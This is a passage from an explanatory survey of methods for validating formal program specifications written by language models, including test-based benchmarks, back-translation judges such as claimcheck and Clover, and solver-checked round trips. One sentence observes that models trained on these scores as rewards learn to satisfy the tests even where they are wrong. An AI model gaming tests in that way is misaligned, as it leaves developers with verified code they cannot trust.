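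| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | Searching [10,20,20,20,30] for 24, with the answer −1 | Accept the answer |
| The postcondition allows any position where the number occurs | Searching [10,20,20,20,30] for 20, with the answer 3 | Reject the answer, because 20 first occurs at position 1 |

The benchmark counts all four errors as failures, but they aren't equally harmful. The precondition that excludes repeats and the postcondition that allows any matching position can let a faulty program verify. The other two mostly cause extra work, since a correct binary search would fail to verify if it had to handle unsorted lists or weren't allowed to return −1. The benchmark also fails a specification that omits a contest's size limit if one of the cases exceeds that limit, although a program verified against it would also handle longer lists.

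To decide whether a specification accepts a case, Agarwal and colleagues first have Verus try to prove that it does, then that it doesn't. If neither proof succeeds, they compile the specification into ordinary Rust and run it. Running it only works if each `forall` covers a limited range, such as the positions in a list, because the compiler turns it into a loop over that range. Contest problems nearly always have such limits. For at least 86% of the problems, at least one model wrote a specification that the tool could run and that passed every case.

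The researchers also checked that the tests were copied correctly. A language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote programs to convert each contest test into Rust values and back into text. The researchers kept a conversion only if the text came back identical for every test, which would have caught the error where 25 should have been 125.

Each agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It could see the problem statement, documentation and three sample tests, all of them cases that its specification should accept. Each problem had more than 200 hidden tests on average. The second column below leaves out the cases that the specification should reject.

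| Language model | Passed every case | Passed every case it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scores nearly as well as Gemini when specifications are tested only on valid inputs and correct answers, but falls 20 points behind when the tests also include wrong answers and invalid inputs. Nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't, which a developer testing only ordinary examples would have missed.

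Many of the specifications written by the three lowest-scoring models didn't compile, so those scores partly measure how well the models know Verus. Unfamiliarity with Verus may also explain some of another result. Agarwal and colleagues found 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, each input had a single right output, and there was a record of the same model attempting the problem in Python. It had solved 153 of them in Python, so it evidently understood most of the problems. But Python is a far more common language than Verus, and the comparison can't separate trouble with the language from trouble with saying exactly what the answer must satisfy.

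The researchers also tried GPT-5.3-Codex as a judge of its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed at least one case. A model judging its own work may repeat its own misreading, so a different judge might do better. Other researchers have their judge compare two English texts instead of reading the formula. All 191 specifications were wrong, so the figure doesn't show how many correct specifications the judge would reject. Still, a one-in-four miss rate on known errors is high for anyone who has a model check specifications because no tests exist.

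Some specifications failed because they omitted a guarantee given in the problem statement. In one task, the program must pick four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given measure, and the statement guarantees that the sticks can form at least one rectangle. Some specifications left this out and so accepted inputs in which no two sticks had the same length. Others accepted a rectangle that wasn't the best available.

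### Which half of the specification is wrong

A single score doesn't tell a developer, or an agent revising its own work, what to change. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, show this with a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification in JML, and the verifier accepted it:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
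ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
    ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

For the input `b`, the postcondition accepts any capital letter, so `Q` would pass. For the input `B`, it accepts any output. The precondition also excludes characters such as `+` and `~`, which the method correctly returns unchanged. Fixing the specification requires a stricter postcondition and a looser precondition.

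An older measure is the fraction of damaged copies of the method that fail to verify. This specification scores 0.36, an empty one scores 0.09, and an exact one scores 0.94 rather than 1 because two of the 33 damaged copies behave just like the original. The measure ranks the three correctly, but when Misu and colleagues removed the faulty precondition, the score rose only to 0.39, and only because the verifier couldn't prove a range check in one damaged copy. An agent that followed the score would have had almost no reason to make this needed repair.

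Spec-Harness gives four scores instead. Two measure how often the precondition accepts valid inputs and how often it rejects inputs that make the method fail. The other two measure how often the postcondition accepts correct outputs and how often it rejects altered ones. Spec-Harness counts an acceptance or rejection only when the verifier has proved it, whereas Lahiri's tool treats a failed proof as a rejection.

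Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications of existing Java methods that a verifier had accepted. Language models wrote 14,187 of them, and two older tools that don't use language models produced the rest. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and a language model had changed the code in 5.6%. The researchers then judged verified specifications with Spec-Harness, and only 35.6% held on most valid executions and also rejected most wrong outputs. When they gave the scores to coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, every agent wrote adequate specifications for more methods, measured on tests the agents hadn't seen.

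Houdini, one of the two older tools, had the highest verification rate in the study. It fills in templates and deletes every line that the verifier refutes, and the results verified for 94% of the methods in one benchmark. Deleting refuted lines helps a specification verify, but it is a poor way to get one that describes the whole method. Houdini's output had no postcondition in one case out of six.

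Spec-Harness builds its tests from the methods it is scoring, so a bug in a method counts as correct behaviour. The researchers also renamed the benchmark's classes and methods so that the models couldn't guess a method's purpose from its name. A high score therefore means that a specification describes the code thoroughly, which is useful to someone documenting old software they trust. A developer checking whether the code does what was intended would need tests from another source.

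### When correct specifications fail too

Checking even a single case takes a lot of work in a proof assistant. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, spent several person-weeks writing Rocq specifications by hand for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small Python tasks. One problem asks for a list whose elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order while the rest stay where they are, so that [5,6,3,4] becomes [4,6,3,5]. Their specification has three clauses, which require that the output has the same elements as the input, that the other positions are unchanged, and that the values at every third position ascend.

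They then scored specifications that six language models had written for the same problems. To pass, a specification had to accept every right answer for its problem, 756 on average, and reject ten wrong ones produced by damaged versions of the reference program. A language model had to write a Rocq proof that the specification accepts each right answer. The share of specifications that passed ranged from 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

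Most of the gap between these figures and the much better ones from Verus-SpecGym probably comes from failed proofs. When Yang and colleagues ran the first part of the test on their own hand-written specifications, the best of the six models could prove all the right answers for only 50 of the 164, or 30%. Experts had reviewed those specifications, so nearly all of the 114 that failed were presumably correct. Gemini's 28% is close to what a perfect set of specifications would have scored.

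The check on wrong answers has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a specification that is too weak. A model first judges whether the specification accepts the wrong answer. If it judges that the specification does, it tries to prove this. If it mistakenly judges that the specification rejects the answer, it attempts no proof and the weak specification passes. Yang and colleagues chose this method because proving a rejection can be harder than proving an acceptance.

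### Comparing with somebody else's specification

Other benchmarks compare the whole formula with one that a person wrote in advance. CLEVER, for the proof assistant Lean, requires the language model to prove that its specification φ is equivalent to the reference specification ψ:

φ(x, y) ⇔ ψ(x, y), for every x and y

Verina, another Lean benchmark, also compares generated specifications with human ones, and reports separately whether they accept what the human ones accept and whether they reject what the human ones reject. A proof of equivalence covers every input and output, so the result doesn't depend on which wrong answers somebody thought to try. It also handles [3,2] correctly, since both specifications should accept it.

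Lahiri had rejected equivalence proofs for his own measure because they give a specification that misses one detail the same mark as `ensures true`. Yang and colleagues add that these proofs are very hard for language models, which rarely succeed. When a proof fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the model couldn't find the proof. Their own results show that failures to find a proof can badly distort a score, even when each proof covers only a single case.

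A more basic problem is that a person wrote the reference specification, and it may be wrong. Yueyang Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, tested the reference specifications in both benchmarks and found that 13 of 188 in Verina and 18 of the 104 they could convert from CLEVER were too weak, about 10% overall. The maintainers of both benchmarks acknowledged the errors, and Verina's have corrected nearly all of theirs. Until a reference is fixed, a model can prove its specification equivalent only by repeating the mistake, so a correct specification fails.

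Feng and Sergey had started with proofs. Lahiri and a colleague, Nik Swamy, recommend writing small tests that ask a verifier to derive the exact output from the specification alone, for example that sorting [3,1,2] must give [1,2,3]. These take milliseconds in Dafny. In Lean, a budget that would cover dozens of them in Dafny ran out after three or four. So Feng and Sergey gave up proving and looked for counterexamples, using property-based testing, in which a tool generates many inputs at random and checks a stated property on each. For a test with input i and right output o, they check that

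- the precondition accepts i
- the postcondition accepts o
- the postcondition accepts no other output for i

If the last check fails even once, the specification allows a second answer. The post's example is a sorting specification that allows extra elements in the result. The tool soon finds that, for an empty list, this specification accepts [0]. The formula printed in the post also has an error that the post doesn't mention, probably a typo. It starts checking at the second element of the input, so for [3,1,2] it also accepts [1,2]. The same check would find this error too.

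Most random outputs are too obviously wrong to be informative, so the tool makes small changes to the right answer, much as Lahiri's does. One CLEVER task is to write a number in binary between two copies of "db", so that 32 becomes db100000db. For 0, the specification accepts both db0db and db/db because it converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of 0. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so a slash counts as 0. A random string would almost never begin and end with "db", but changing one character of the right answer finds the error at once.

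Verina's specification for finding the last position of a number in a sorted array had a similar fault. For an empty array and the number 0, it accepts position 0 as well as −1, because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program reads past the end of an array. It also accepts −2 for any input, because it sets no lower bound on the result.

Tests catch such faults with little effort. But the third check, like DafnyCert, would flag a correct specification for finding shared elements, because the specification allows [3,2] as well as [2,3]. Lahiri considered the same check in 2024 and decided against it for this reason. Feng and Sergey suggest letting the user define when two answers count as the same.

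### Opposite meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Anyone comparing these papers has to watch the vocabulary, because the same word can describe opposite properties.

| Work | Accepting correct behaviour | Rejecting wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | Correctness or soundness | Completeness |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Completeness | Soundness |
| Misu and colleagues | Correctness | Completeness |
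| Feng and Sergey | Soundness | Uniqueness |

Both uses of "sound" are reasonable. Agarwal and colleagues treat a specification as a filter, which is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour. Lahiri treats it more like a list of claims about the correct output, which is sound if all the claims are true. An "unsound" postcondition lets wrong programs verify in the first sense and blocks correct ones in the second, so a reader who applies one paper's definition to the other will look for the wrong kind of error.

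### What a perfect score leaves open

A specification can pass every test and still be wrong about an input the tests don't include. The empty-array fault in Verina appears only when the program is searching for 0. If it is searching for 5, the specification correctly rejects position 0, so a test suite that included an empty array could easily miss the fault. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding cases kept lowering the models' success rates, though by less each time. This suggests that their 200 or so cases per problem catch most of the errors that cases of the same kind can catch.

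The tests can also be wrong in the same way as the specification. Feng and Sergey found a reference program in CLEVER that computes the running maximum of a list but starts the maximum at 0, so for the list [−3] it returns [0] instead of [−3]. If somebody used that program to produce the expected outputs, a correct specification would fail and a faulty one could pass. The risk grows when a model drafts both the tests and the specification, or when developers use these scores as training rewards, since the model then learns to satisfy the tests even where they are wrong.

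The scores also don't measure whether a specification is readable. Feng and Sergey mention one that defines sorting as "whatever merge sort returns". It classifies every case correctly, but a reviewer would have to check an algorithm instead of a short description.

All of these studies used small programs with one input and one output. Contest problems are especially convenient because their authors spell out every limit and the site has a checker for the answers. A test case for IronFleet's missing guarantee would have to be a sequence of messages in which the same request arrives twice. Somebody would also have had to record that adding two to the counter was wrong, and IronFleet's developers didn't agree that it was.

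## claimcheck: translating a specification back into English

Scoring a specification with tests requires knowing the right answers, but often the only record of what people wanted is a sentence or two of English. One alternative is to give a language model both the English and the specification and ask whether they agree. This direct judge makes many mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, approved a quarter of its own faulty Verus specifications. Amster and colleagues think part of the trouble is that the requirement biases the model's reading of the specification. A model that has just processed the words "sort a list" tends to read the specification as describing sorting, and may do so even if the prompt tells it not to.

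Their tool, claimcheck, keeps the requirement away from the model that interprets the formula. It began as a hackathon project for Dafny lemmas. Fernanda Graciolli, in *New open tool*, the newsletter of the company Midspiral, presented it as a way to check that a proved guarantee is the one the developers wanted. A run has two steps:

1. A language model called the informaliser receives the formal text and any definitions needed to interpret it. It writes a back-translation, a plain-English account of what the text guarantees. It never receives the requirement.
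2. A second model, the judge, receives the requirement and the back-translation, but not the formal text. It decides whether the two express the same guarantee and names any difference.

For example, in the faulty contract for a Dafny method called `remove_front`, the slice `a[0..a.Length - 1]` drops the last element of the array instead of the first. The informaliser wrote that c, the returned array, contains the elements from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, and added in brackets that this means "all elements except the last one". Without the bracketed note, a reader could think the last element was included, because its index is `a.Length - 1`. The judge then rejected the contract because the back-translation removes the last element, whereas the requirement was to remove the first.

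Dafny, IronSpec's mutations and DafnyCert would all miss this error, but claimcheck can find it because it uses the requirement, which doesn't contain the mistake. The informaliser described the slice correctly even though the method's name hints at the requirement. A weaker model could be misled by such a name when the contract is wrong.

The method depends on language models being better at describing formulas than at writing them. Amster and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Codex, an early code-writing model, translated Isabelle into English far more reliably than it translated English into Isabelle.

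### A benchmark that doesn't reward spotting edits

To test a judge, researchers need pairs of requirement and formal text that they know agree or disagree. They usually make the disagreeing pairs by damaging correct ones. Amster and colleagues point out that a judge could then get every correct pair right by approving whatever looks unedited, regardless of meaning, because only the wrong pairs contain edits.

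They therefore added harmless rewrites, which change the text of a specification but not its meaning. CloverBench, a set of textbook Dafny programs, supplies the Dafny pairs. The paper shows every version of its method for swapping two integers, where X and Y are the starting values and x and y are the results:

| Version | Requirement | Contract | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swap two integers | `x == Y` and `y == X`, as two postconditions | Yes |
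| Damaged requirement | Assign the second integer to the first integer | Unchanged | No |
| Damaged contract | Swap two integers | Also requires `X == 0` and ensures `y == 0` | No |
| Damaged contract and code | Swap two integers | `x == X` and `y == Y` | No |
| Harmless rewrite | Swap two integers | `(x == Y) && (y == X)`, as one postcondition | Yes |

The Lean, Isabelle and Rocq pairs come from PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition, stated formally in all three languages. Amster and colleagues damaged these statements by negating them and changing "for all" to "there exists". In Lean they also altered numbers and switched between strict and non-strict inequalities. Their harmless rewrites include adding "and true" and negating a statement twice.

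| Language | Unedited, correct | Rewritten, still correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 62 | 118 | 182 | 362 |
| Lean | 293 | 338 | 665 | 1,296 |
| Isabelle | 285 | 325 | 310 | 920 |
| Rocq | 185 | 248 | 223 | 656 |

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs, and more than half of the correct ones are rewrites. Dafny and Lean proved each of their rewrites equivalent to the original. For the Isabelle and Rocq rewrites, the researchers relied on laws of logic that hold for any statement, such as that "P and true" means the same as P. Only the 362 Dafny pairs concern programs. The rest are mathematical theorems, which test whether a model can interpret formal text but not whether it understands what software should do.

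An early version of the experiment had its own leak. Claimcheck's prompts included each pair's identifier, which recorded the edit (for example, `putnam_1962_a1__control__true_and`), but the direct judge's prompts did not. The researchers shortened the identifiers and reran everything.

### What the back-translation added

The researchers measured macro recall, the average of two success rates:

½ × (correct pairs accepted ÷ all correct pairs + wrong pairs rejected ÷ all wrong pairs)

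A judge that accepts everything gets 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%. The average gives both kinds of pair equal weight, however many there are of each.

The direct judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the requirement and the formal text and answered yes or no. A second version also received hints that listed rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged and kinds of mismatch to look for. claimcheck used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as informaliser and Sonnet as judge, with the same hints.

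| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct judge with hints | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, judge also gets the formal text | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

claimcheck beat the direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points. The fairer comparison is with the judge that had the same hints, and there the gain was 4.2 to 6.0 points.

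These averages combine different results for Dafny and Lean. On Dafny, claimcheck accepted more of the correct pairs than the judge with hints (about 92% against 86%) and rejected slightly more of the wrong ones (94.5% against 92.3%). On Lean, it accepted far more of the correct pairs but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (88.4% against 95.9%). That amounts to about 105 fewer false alarms and about 50 more wrong statements accepted. Macro recall counts this as an improvement, but a team that wants to catch faulty specifications might disagree, because a false alarm takes a second look to resolve, while a faulty specification that is accepted may stay in a verified program for years.

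Amster and colleagues then changed one part of claimcheck at a time to find the source of the gain. When they removed the back-translation and had the judge compare the requirement directly with the formal text, the score was 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than when the judge got both the back-translation and the formal text. Without the back-translation, claimcheck scored below the direct judge with hints on every language, so the extra instructions in claimcheck's prompts don't account for the gain.

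Giving the informaliser the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. All of the loss was on wrong pairs, where the rejection rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This is good evidence for the theory behind the tool, since an informaliser given the requirement should tend to repeat it and so hide a mismatch.

More surprisingly, the judge did worse when it also received the formal text. Its score fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mostly because it rejected more correct pairs. The hints included rewrites that the researchers had used to build the benchmark, which could have given the judge the answers. Removing some of these rewrites from the hints changed the score by less than a point.

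### The strongest judge barely needed it

Amster and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other judges and kept Haiku as the informaliser. These are the results for Lean:

| Judge | Direct | Direct with hints | claimcheck, judge also gets the formal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7% | 55.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4% | 72.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
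| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode off, did little better than chance as a direct judge, and back-translation added 27 points. In all four languages, claimcheck with Gemini scored within a point of the direct judge with hints. The researchers ran this comparison only on the weaker version of claimcheck, whose judge also receives the formal text, so the standard version might have helped Gemini a little more.

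A single call to Gemini with the hints beat the best version of claimcheck with Sonnet in every language, by between 2.5 and 7.7 points. Anyone who can afford the stronger judge should probably switch to it before adding a back-translation. Back-translation may still be useful because it gives a person a short text to compare with the requirement, but Amster and colleagues did not test this with people. Siu and colleagues found that people judged English versions of formulas no more accurately than the formulas themselves, although the participants had to work out consequences rather than compare two descriptions.

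Gemini's scores also suggest that the benchmark is too easy to separate good methods, as Amster and colleagues admit. Negated statements, the easiest errors in the benchmark to notice, make up 92% of the wrong pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. Each pair has only one contract or theorem, short enough for a model to compare easily with its requirement. The benchmark contains nothing like seL4's abstract specification, which has 4,900 lines.

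The errors are also artificial. A person or model that misunderstands a requirement is more likely to leave out a case or resolve an ambiguity the wrong way than to negate the requirement.

Comparing a requirement with its specification can't reveal that both are too weak. CloverBench includes 60 wrong programs in which somebody weakened the requirement and the contract together. The two texts then often agree, and claimcheck would be right to report a match, but neither describes what people wanted. The researchers left these pairs out of their benchmark because they couldn't label them by rule. In practice, the same problem arises when a developer writes a vague request and gets an equally vague specification.

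### Clover's six checks

The Dafny pairs come from an earlier system built on the same idea. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, start with three things: a program, its formal annotations (the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants), and an English description called a docstring. Dafny first checks the program against the annotations. GPT-4 then regenerates one item from another in five ways, and the system compares each new version with the original:

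| Regenerated from | New version | How Clover compares it with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Program | Runs both programs on the same inputs |
| Docstring | Program | Runs both programs on the same inputs |
| Annotations | Docstring | Asks GPT-4 whether the two texts describe the same behaviour |
| Program | Docstring | Asks GPT-4 whether the two texts describe the same behaviour |
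| Docstring | Annotations | Has Dafny try to prove them equivalent |

One method's docstring is "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a". GPT-4 saw only the annotations and wrote that the method returns the maximum value, which is at least as large as every element and is itself an element. A second call, with no memory of the first, judged the two texts equivalent. Clover allows three attempts at a docstring, and the check passes if any of them matches.

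A program has to pass all six checks. In the best configuration, Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs in CloverBench and none of the incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in MBPP-DFY-50, an existing human-written dataset.

Back-translating the annotations caught far fewer wrong programs on its own. According to Amster and colleagues, it accepted all 60 correct programs that Sun and colleagues evaluated, but with a single attempt it rejected only 40 to 70% of each class of wrong ones, so the other checks had to catch the rest. Sun and colleagues give much of the credit for Clover's perfect record on wrong programs to the two checks in which Dafny supplies a proof, and to the comparison of programs by running them.

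claimcheck rejected 94.5% of the wrong Dafny pairs, which looks like a large improvement over Clover's back-translation. But GPT-4 is a much older model than Sonnet 4.6, and Sun and colleagues never tried a judge that received both texts at once. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the models.

### Where the direct judge won

The one earlier head-to-head comparison instead favoured the direct judge. According to Amster and colleagues, *Mathesis* (2025), which describes a system for proving theorems stated in ordinary language, tested both methods by having the model DeepSeek-V3 judge Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled by hand. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The round trip through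 English scored 0.65 and the direct judge scored 0.85.

Amster and colleagues stress that their harmless rewrites stop a judge from scoring by spotting edits. That can't explain this result, because models wrote the Lean statements in the *Mathesis* experiment, with no planted edits to spot. Other differences might. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and judged the back-translations, and an inaccurate description makes a correct statement look wrong. The errors were also ones models had actually made, which may survive translation into English better than a planted negation does. Nobody has run both methods on both datasets, so these explanations are guesses, but the result is a reason not to assume that claimcheck's gains will carry over to real mistakes.

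*Mathesis* uses a more careful direct judge, LeanScorer, which splits a problem into its premises and conclusions and rates each one against the Lean statement as a perfect match (1), a minor inconsistency (0.5) or a major inconsistency (0). A formula then combines the ratings into one score. *FormalRx* (2026), a later project on errors in formal statements, rebuilt LeanScorer with the same model, counted statements scoring at least 0.6 as correct, and got results comparable to the original ones.

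Others use both methods side by side. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), which audits a textbook that an automated pipeline translated into Lean, one judge compares the Lean with the book directly, and another compares the book with a back-translation by a model that hasn't received the book's text. The direct judge must answer two questions before it gives a score:

- If the Lean statement is true, does the textbook's statement follow?
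- If the textbook's statement is true, does the Lean statement follow?

A Lean statement gets the top score if both answers are yes. If only the first answer is yes, the statement is a generalisation and gets the middle score. If the first answer is no, it doesn't capture the textbook statement and normally gets the lowest score.

These questions also help with program specifications, but there a stronger statement can be a problem. A theorem that proves more than the book asks for is still good, whereas a postcondition that demands more than the requirement may reject correct programs, as the sorting postcondition that compared lists instead of multisets did. claimcheck only reports whether the two texts express the same guarantee, although its judge also labels the kind of mismatch.

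### Comparing clause by clause

A judge that compares two English texts can also be too sensitive to wording. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) reports this problem in an early version of Monty, a tool that turns a sentence about a Java method into a formal JML assertion. When models were asked whether the back-translation was equivalent to the original sentence, they flagged harmless differences in phrasing.

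Monty now has a model identify the substantive clauses in the requirement and the back-translation, then check that the back-translation includes every clause of the requirement and adds no others. The model scores the match from −1 (a contradiction) to 1 (a perfect match). Monty repeats this eight times and keeps only candidates whose average score is above 0.6.

One example is a method that inserts an element into a list. If the index is valid, the inserted element must be at that index after the insertion. Valid indices run from 0 through the list's old size, because a program may add an element at the end. One candidate assertion required the index to be less than the old size. Its back-translation repeated this condition, and the judge noticed that it missed the case of adding at the end. The candidate was eliminated because of its average of 0.525.

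Another faulty candidate got a perfect score. Its back-translation read, in part, "the element at that index equals the inserted element", which is what the requirement asks for. But the assertion used a form of equality that crashes when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for a missing value. The English word "equals" doesn't distinguish this form from others, so the back-translation did not show the error. Monty caught it only because it also runs every candidate on automatically generated inputs. The error in the faulty sorting specification could be missed in the same way if an informaliser summed up its formula as "the output is sorted".

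Liu and colleagues compared several ways of scoring candidates. They measured each by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AUC over all datasets |
|---|---|
| Direct judge | 0.622 |
| Simple round trip | 0.610 |
| Clause by clause, without the surrounding code | 0.618 |
| Clause by clause, with the surrounding code | 0.659 |

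Every method did only slightly better than guessing. The simple round trip scored slightly below the direct judge, as in the *Mathesis* comparison, and the clause-by-clause method beat it only when the model also received the method signatures and documentation. Even with that information, the clause-by-clause method had the second-lowest score on assertions about buggy code.

Monty as a whole did better than these figures suggest. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, 75% of first attempts at the main set of 416 tasks were correct, compared with 91.6% of the answers Monty gave. But Monty answered only about 344 of the tasks, and the number of correct answers hardly changed (312 before, 315 after). It mainly helps by withholding answers that are probably wrong, which is useful if a person is ready to write the missing assertions. With Claude Opus 4.8, on a smaller set of tasks, Monty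 raised accuracy only from 90.6% to 92.6%. As with claimcheck, the check had fewer errors to catch when the model was better.

### Turning the English back into a formula

All of these tools rely on a language model to compare English with English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, wanted a comparison that a solver could make exactly, so they translated the English back into logic. Their material was 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. The procedure has three stages, each a separate call to a language model that keeps no memory of the others:

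1. Translate the rule into a formula, φ.
2. Translate φ back into English, without the original rule.
3. Translate that English into a second formula, ψ, without the original rule or φ.

A solver then checks whether φ and ψ mean the same thing. It can only do this if both use the same vocabulary, so the researchers prepared a fixed list of terms for each area of law, such as one for the speed of a vehicle at a given time.

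Take an invented rule that vehicles other than emergency vehicles may not exceed 30 miles per hour in a school zone. The first formula might be:

for every vehicle v and time t, inSchoolZone(v, t) ∧ ¬emergency(v) ⇒ speed(v, t) ≤ 30

Suppose the second stage loses the exception, so that ψ is the same formula without ¬emergency(v). The researchers ask the solver, Z3, whether any situation makes the two formulas differ, which is the query

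Is ¬(φ = ψ) satisfiable?

Here the answer is yes. The solver can produce an example, an ambulance doing 50 in a school zone, that satisfies φ but violates ψ. If the solver proves that no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent. Every query took less than a second.

An exact test of equivalence is much stricter than checking that a proof assistant accepts a statement. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) checked only acceptance in their exploratory round trips through four proof assistants, so they couldn't tell whether a statement had kept its meaning. They also examined 322 translations into Lean from other proof assistants. Lean had accepted all of them, but they could show that only 54% were equivalent to the reference statement. Some of the rest may be equivalent too, because the search for a proof was limited.

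### Diagnosis and repair

When the formulas differ, a language model examines the rule, both formulas and the English in between, and decides which stage first went wrong. The system repairs that stage, using the model's explanation, and reruns the later ones. It tries this up to three times. The researchers compared this with repairing a randomly chosen stage and with starting again from the rule. These are the numbers of rules whose two formulas matched in the end:

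| Law and model | No repair | Repair a random stage | Start again | Repair the diagnosed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 (150 rules) | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 (150 rules) | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 (77 rules) | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 (76 rules) | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |

Diagnosis helped when Claude did it. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first stage in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife, mostly because its prompt had it check the stages in order and stop at the first fault. Its repairs therefore amounted to starting again. When the researchers had Claude do the diagnosis and kept GPT-5.2 for the translations and repairs, the last column rose to 136 and 72.

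There were 26 rules that none of the methods could repair. Some needed a term that the vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, exceptions, or limits that depended on something else, and the translations tended to lose these details.

Much of the rise from 67 to 128 comes from improving the check itself rather than the rules' formulas. Claude located the fault in the third stage in 55% of its attempts on traffic rules and 60% on wildlife. Repairing that stage rewrites ψ, which exists just for the comparison, and leaves φ, the formula somebody would use, unchanged. Only about a quarter of the diagnoses for traffic and a third for wildlife led to a new φ.

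### When both formulas are wrong

To check whether matching formulas were also faithful to the law, the researchers had a small separate model compare each original rule with its back-translation and flag pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. After repair with diagnosis, the model flagged rules with non-matching formulas 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules with matching formulas, but it still flagged about 16% of the matching ones. These rates are rough because the model is unreliable on legal text.

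One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 with a matching partner, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 without one, eight were faithful and three had minor faults. The verdict was somewhat informative, but most of the formulas it flagged were faithful. The sample contained no seriously wrong formula, so it couldn't show whether the check would catch one.

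Amrollahi and colleagues warn that φ and ψ can match even when both are wrong, because the first stage can drop a condition from the rule and ψ can repeat the omission. Their example understates the problem. The solver never receives the rule, so if the second stage describes φ accurately and the third stage formalises that description accurately, ψ will match φ however badly φ misrepresents the rule.

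For example, the method for removing the front element of an array has a faulty contract that drops the last element instead. An accurate back-translation of the contract describes an array with every element except the last. An accurate formula for that description drops the last element again, so a solver would prove the two contracts equivalent. claimcheck catches the error because its judge compares the description with the requirement, which the solver isn't given.

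Strictly, then, a mismatch between φ and ψ is evidence of a mistake in the second or third stage. This fits the finding that eight of the 11 formulas without a matching partner were faithful. The verdict is still some evidence about the first stage, probably because a rule that is hard to formalise is also hard to describe, so errors tend to occur together. Amrollahi and colleagues suggest adding a comparison with the original rule to the repair loop, which would address the gap more directly.

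Clover's check in the other direction also avoids it, because GPT-4 writes new annotations from the docstring without seeing the old ones. Dafny then tries to prove the two sets equivalent. But a request such as "remove duplicates" has two reasonable readings, and a model that chose one the first time will probably choose it again.

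## Cedar: comparing a verified reference model with the production program

An English requirement such as "remove duplicates" leaves cases open, while a program does something for every input. If the specification can also be run, developers can run it and the program on the same inputs and investigate every difference. This is called differential testing, and Csmith was used to compare C compilers this way.

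Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses this comparison for Cedar, a language for access rules, where the production program has to match the specification. AWS also used it for AuthV2, which replaced an older engine, but there the specification had to match a program that was already running.

### What Cedar decides

Developers use Cedar to write down who may do what in an application. The application sends each request to Cedar's authoriser, which checks it against the policies and answers allow or deny. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes two policies for an application that stores documents. In Cedar they look roughly like this:

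```
permit(principal, action, resource is Document)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"edit",
       resource in Folder::"Trash");
```

The principal is the user making the request. The first policy lets users do anything with documents they own. The second stops everyone from editing documents in the Trash folder or its subfolders. If Alice tries to edit a draft she owns that is in the Trash folder, her request matches both policies. Cedar denies it, because a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. Cedar also denies Bob's request to edit a draft of Alice's that is not in the trash, because no policy permits it.

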